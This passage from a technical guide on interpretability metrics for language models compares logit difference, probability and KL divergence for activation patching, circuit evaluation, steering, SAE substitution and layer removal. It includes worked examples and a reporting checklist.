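Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed how much this choice can matter. Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in its middle feed-forward layers while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this proposal on 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject, restored the original feed-forward outputs five layers at a time, and measured how much each patch recovered the correct answer.

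They corrupted the subject in two ways. Token replacement swaps it for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to its embeddings. For each method, they added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the corresponding sum at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
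|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token has a much larger effect than other positions when measured by probability, but only a slightly larger one when measured by logit difference. With Gaussian noise, which position has the larger effect depends on the measure.

This is probably partly because measuring effects in probability exaggerates the large ones when the starting probability is low. Suppose the corrupted run gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01. Patching one position raises its log-odds by 4, and patching another raises them by 2. The first effect is twice as large as the second in log-odds but 5.8 times as large in probability, which rises by 0.345 and 0.059 respectively.

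The experiment does not show which measure locates facts correctly, because nobody knows independently where the facts are. The result is old and comes from a small model, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any softmax output, so a heatmap of probabilities with one bright spot is weak evidence that the other positions contribute little.

### When a logit difference rises for the wrong reason

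A logit difference can rise because the correct answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can therefore score well merely by breaking the model. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any damage that flattens the distribution lowers that answer's probability most.

Suppose the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in". The logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 6 on the first prompt and −6 on the second. Researchers usually scale the effect of a patch to these two values:

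recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

If a patch damages the model's computation so much that all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary become equally likely, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is 6/12, or 50%, even though the model's output contains no information about the Colosseum.

The log-probability of the correct answer, "Rome", shows the problem. If the corrupted run gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.0022, which is a log-probability of −6.1. After the patch, the log-probability of "Rome" is −10.8, so "Rome" has become less likely. KL from the original prompt's distribution also shows the problem, rising from about 5.4 to more than 9.

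Log-probability hardly rises once the model already gives the answer most of the probability, and it can't distinguish a component that promotes "Rome" from one that promotes every city. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures give different results. This is reasonable as long as the researcher also looks at the two answers separately.

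### Components that hurt performance

A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections (edges) between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace the activations of everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

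Some attention heads in this circuit work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda tried to detect two of them by patching one head at a time, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With token replacement, logit difference and KL detected both heads, but probability missed one. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and the missed head caused one of 0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while logit difference could still detect them.

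Harmful components cause a second problem when researchers score a whole circuit. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and three components contribute to the logit difference. A adds 3, B adds 2 and C subtracts 2, so the full model has a logit difference of 3:

| Components kept | Logit difference | Share of the full model's | KL from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | 100% | 0 |
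| A and B | 5 | 167% | 0.053 |
| A and C | 1 | 33% | 0.170 |
| A | 3 | 100% | 0 |

A researcher looking for the circuit with the highest logit difference would leave out C and get a circuit that performs better than the model it should explain. Arthur Conmy and colleagues proposed KL as a remedy in 2023, because it penalises any departure from the full model, even one that improves the answer. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL also responds to variation the researcher may not care about.

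In the last row, KL also misses the omission of B and C, because they cancel exactly and leaving both out doesn't change the output. In a real vocabulary, B and C would usually affect other tokens differently, so KL would detect the omission but the logit difference would not. Removing components from the full model one at a time is a safer test, because removing B lowers the logit difference to 1 and removing C raises it to 5.

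### How much the measure changes circuit results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help with a task, and others want to find every component with a strong effect. The benchmark therefore has two scores, CPR and CMD. Both start from the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, measured from a baseline with every component ablated, and both combine this share over circuits of many sizes. CPR increases with the share, while CMD measures how far the share is from 100% in either direction. With a baseline of 0, the circuit of A and B would do best on CPR, but by CMD it would be as wrong as the circuit of A and C.

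How the methods compared depended on the score. One method, UGS, learns which edges it can remove without changing the model's behaviour. On IOI, it had a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, matching the best method overall, while random circuits scored 0.75 and 0.72. Its CPR scores were less competitive. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, since UGS optimises for preserving behaviour rather than finding helpful components.

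CMD still considers only two answers, so it can't replace KL. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports KL as well as accuracy because accuracy on a list of candidates doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the rest of the model's output.

Other recent evidence suggests that the choice between KL and a task measure often matters less than the rest of the procedure. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that KL became infinite when probabilities underflowed to zero, but their KL experiments led to qualitatively the same conclusions as those with logit or probability differences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that KL correlated highly with circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. This result concerns how to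 evaluate finished circuits, and does not show that a search based on KL would select the same edges as one based on logit difference.

In the same study, changing other settings produced almost entirely different circuits. One task asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of a search method, which differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which replacement activations they used, found circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). Their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so measuring how well each reproduces the model's predictions would not have revealed how little they had in common. Resampling the prompts also changed the circuits, with an average overlap of 0.56 across models and tasks. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this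 overlap with every circuit.

The order of averaging can matter as well. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-evaluated the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Dividing the circuit's value by the model's on each prompt and then averaging gave much higher percentages than averaging both values first. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference there was close to zero. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.2 and 0.5:

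- Averaging first gives 1.85/2.05, or 90%.
- Dividing first gives 80% and 500%, with an average of 290%.

Averaging first is usually safer, but it can hide prompts on which the circuit fails. Wu and colleagues attribute extreme scores on single prompts largely to how the score is defined rather than to defects in the circuit.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders also show that the type of ablation partly determines what counts as the right circuit. In one small transformer built to run a known program, an edge carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so a circuit found with this method must include the edge. If the edge's activation is instead replaced with one from another prompt, the position information stays intact and the circuit can omit the edge. Both circuits are valid, and choosing a different output measure would not settle which to prefer.

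### Measures and controls for five interventions

The following choices are defaults that a researcher can adapt to the question:

| Intervention | Activation measure | Output measure | Task measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Relative L2 distance at later layers | Forward KL | Logit difference or log-odds of the answer | The same ablation on other components of the same kind |
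| Patching | Cosine between the patch's effect and the full difference between the two prompts, at a later layer | KL from the second prompt's distribution, with and without the patch | Logit difference, scaled to the two prompts | A patch from an unrelated prompt |
| Steering | Relative L2 distance at the site, and the cosine between the added vector and the later change | Forward and reverse KL, on target prompts and unrelated ones | Logit difference, and ratings of generated text | Random vectors matched by length, then by KL |
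| SAE substitution | Explained variance without the first token | Forward KL and the change in loss, per token | Logit difference on the task the SAE should help explain | The difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the length of the error |
| Layer removal | One minus the cosine between the layer's input and output | Forward KL | Accuracy on tasks not used to choose the layer | Removal of other layers |

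**Ablation** tests whether the model needed a component, so forward KL is the natural measure, with the clean prediction as the reference. When the model is confident, KL can stay near zero even if the ablation halves the answer's logit lead, which is why the table adds a logit difference or log-odds. Distances at later layers can show whether other components made up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.9. Setting activations to zero may do harm almost anywhere, so ablating similar components shows whether the damage is specific to the chosen one.

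**Patching.** Here the second prompt supplies a target. If p_s is the second prompt's output distribution, Zhang and Nanda's version of the KL effect is

KL(p_s || unpatched) − KL(p_s || patched)

which is positive if the patch moves the output towards the target. (For noising, where the patch should break the behaviour, forward KL is an equally sensible choice.) The cosine at a later layer compares two change vectors, so a massive activation that both prompts share cancels out. The patch from an unrelated prompt shows how much of the effect comes merely from removing the original activation.

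**Steering.** A steering vector should change one thing and leave the rest alone, so judging its success takes more than one measure. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) train interventions on an objective with three terms. The first, a logit difference, rewards switching between a correct and a wrong answer, such as "Italy" and "France" after "Rome is in". The second, reverse KL, penalises other changes to the output. The third keeps the number of altered activations small.

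Full-vocabulary KL also penalises the intended change, though. Suppose the clean run gives "Italy" 0.6, "France" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.2 together. Swapping the first two probabilities gives a KL of 0.44 in either direction, although no other token has changed. Splitting KL into two parts solves this:

KL(p || q) = KL over {Italy, France, all others combined} + p(others) × KL among the others

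The last factor uses the probabilities of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1 in each run, and is 0 in this example. Researchers measuring side effects should report that factor, ideally with the full KL.

**SAE substitution.** The reconstruction should preserve everything the model does with the activation, so a measure that covers the whole vocabulary is appropriate. Explained variance is zero for an SAE that always returns the mean activation, while cosine similarity can still be high. The change in loss shows whether the predictions got better or worse. Average KL on ordinary text can be low even if the SAE fails on one behaviour, so an SAE meant to explain how a model adds numbers also needs to be tested on addition.

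**Layer removal.** Someone who removes layers usually wants a smaller model that still answers correctly, so accuracy matters most. Cosine similarity is only a quick first filter, since it predicted the loss of accuracy poorly in tests on single layers. Forward KL helps to interpret surprising results. If removing a layer leaves accuracy the same but produces a high KL, the layer was doing something the task didn't need. It is also useful to measure, as *Circuit Condensation* does, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text and accuracy at predicting the last words of passages, using datasets that played no part in choosing what to remove.

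### A worked steering case

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream to make a model more positive about films. The prompts are unfinished reviews such as "The film was", and the task measure is the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible". The control adds random vectors of the same length. All figures in this example are invented:

| Measure, averaged over prompts | Steering vector | Norm-matched control |
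|---|---|---|
| Cosine at the site | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Forward KL | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| JSD | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Rise in logit difference | 3 | 0.1 |

The cosine shows only that the doses match, since any perpendicular vector half as long as the activation would give 0.894.

Measured by KL, the steering vector changes the predictions ten times as much as a random direction of the same length, so the later layers are unusually sensitive to it. The KL values don't show whether the change has anything to do with films or praise, since a vector that made the model switch to French could also give 0.40.

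JSD adds little here, because both JSD values are close to a quarter of the KL, as expected for moderate changes. It does bound how much probability the steering vector moved. Total variation is at least 0.09/0.693, or 0.13, and at most √(2 × 0.09), or 0.42, so the vector moved between 13% and 42% of the probability on average.

Only the logit difference measures the intended effect. Steering multiplies the probability of "great" relative to "terrible" by about 20, compared with 1.1 for the control. The researcher should still check the two words separately. The logit difference would rise by 3 if the log-probability of "great" rose by 2 and that of "terrible" fell by 1, as intended. It would also rise by 3 if they fell by 1 and 4, but then both words would have become less likely.

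A remaining objection is that the random vector may have been too weak. KL grows with the square of a small change, so the control would need to be about √10, or 3.2, times as long to reach a KL of 0.40. If its effect on the logit difference grew in proportion to length, the longer control would raise the logit difference by about 0.32, a ninth of the steering vector's effect. Activation plateaus can make this estimate wrong, so it doesn't replace running the longer control.

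So far, all the measurements come from film reviews. Suppose KL is also 0.40 on prompts about chemistry and train timetables. The finding that the vector favours "great" over "terrible" in reviews would stand, but the researcher could no longer claim that it affects only opinions about films. The researcher should then check which tokens contribute to the KL. If they are words of praise, the vector is adding praise where it doesn't belong. If they have nothing in common, the vector probably damages the model in general, and the researcher could measure how badly by testing accuracy on unrelated tasks.

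A smaller vector may offer a better compromise. If the changes are small, halving the vector would lower KL to about 0.10, while the logit difference would still rise by about 1.5. If KL on the unrelated prompts were low, the researcher would have to check that the model was not too confident on those prompts for a moderate intervention to show up in KL.

### What to report

Numerical precision needs more care when the effects are tiny. Circuit discovery often involves scoring thousands of edges, many of which hardly change the output. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that rounding errors affected 19 to 59% of edge scores in circuit analyses of GPT-2 models. Most of the affected scores were very small, so the errors matter more for ranking minor edges than for finding the main ones.

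Yang and colleagues object to the usual advice of setting negative KL values to zero, because this hides a sign of numerical error and leaves many inaccurate positive values unchanged. The calculation should start from the logits, as in the earlier KL code, because computing the KL sum at higher precision can't undo rounding already present in the log-probabilities.

Their corrected formula also avoids the subtraction of nearly equal numbers. It is equivalent to

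KL(p || q) = Σ [ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) − p_i + q_i ]

The two added terms make every token's contribution non-negative, and they cancel over the whole vocabulary because both distributions sum to 1. In the earlier example with "Rome", "Paris" and "the", the contributions change from 0.497, −0.161 and −0.017 to 0.121, 0.193 and 0.004, and the total is still 0.318. Schulman's k3 estimator uses the same addition. The addition helps at very small values only if the code computes each bracket with functions designed for small differences, such as *expm1*, rather than term by term.

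The checklist below covers what a reader needs in order to interpret or repeat a measurement. The last column shows how a researcher might fill it in for the steering case, again with invented details:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which distribution comes first in KL | KL(clean \|\| steered) |
| Log base | Nats or bits, and whether a Jensen-Shannon value is the divergence or its square root | Nats, divergence |
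| Site | Where the intervention acts and where each activation measure applies | Residual stream after layer 14, cosine at the same place |
| Positions | Which tokens the intervention changes and which ones the average includes | Vector added at every token, outputs compared at the last |
| Text | The source and number of prompts, and whether the text is fixed or generated | 200 fixed film-review prompts, 200 unrelated ones |
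| Summary statistic | Mean, median or sum, the order of averaging, and the interval | Mean over prompts, 95% bootstrap interval over prompts |
| Control | What it matches and how many draws it uses | 40 random directions of equal length |
| Precision | The number format of the model and of the KL calculation, and the KL between two clean runs | Model in bfloat16, KL in 64 bits, 0.0004 between clean runs |
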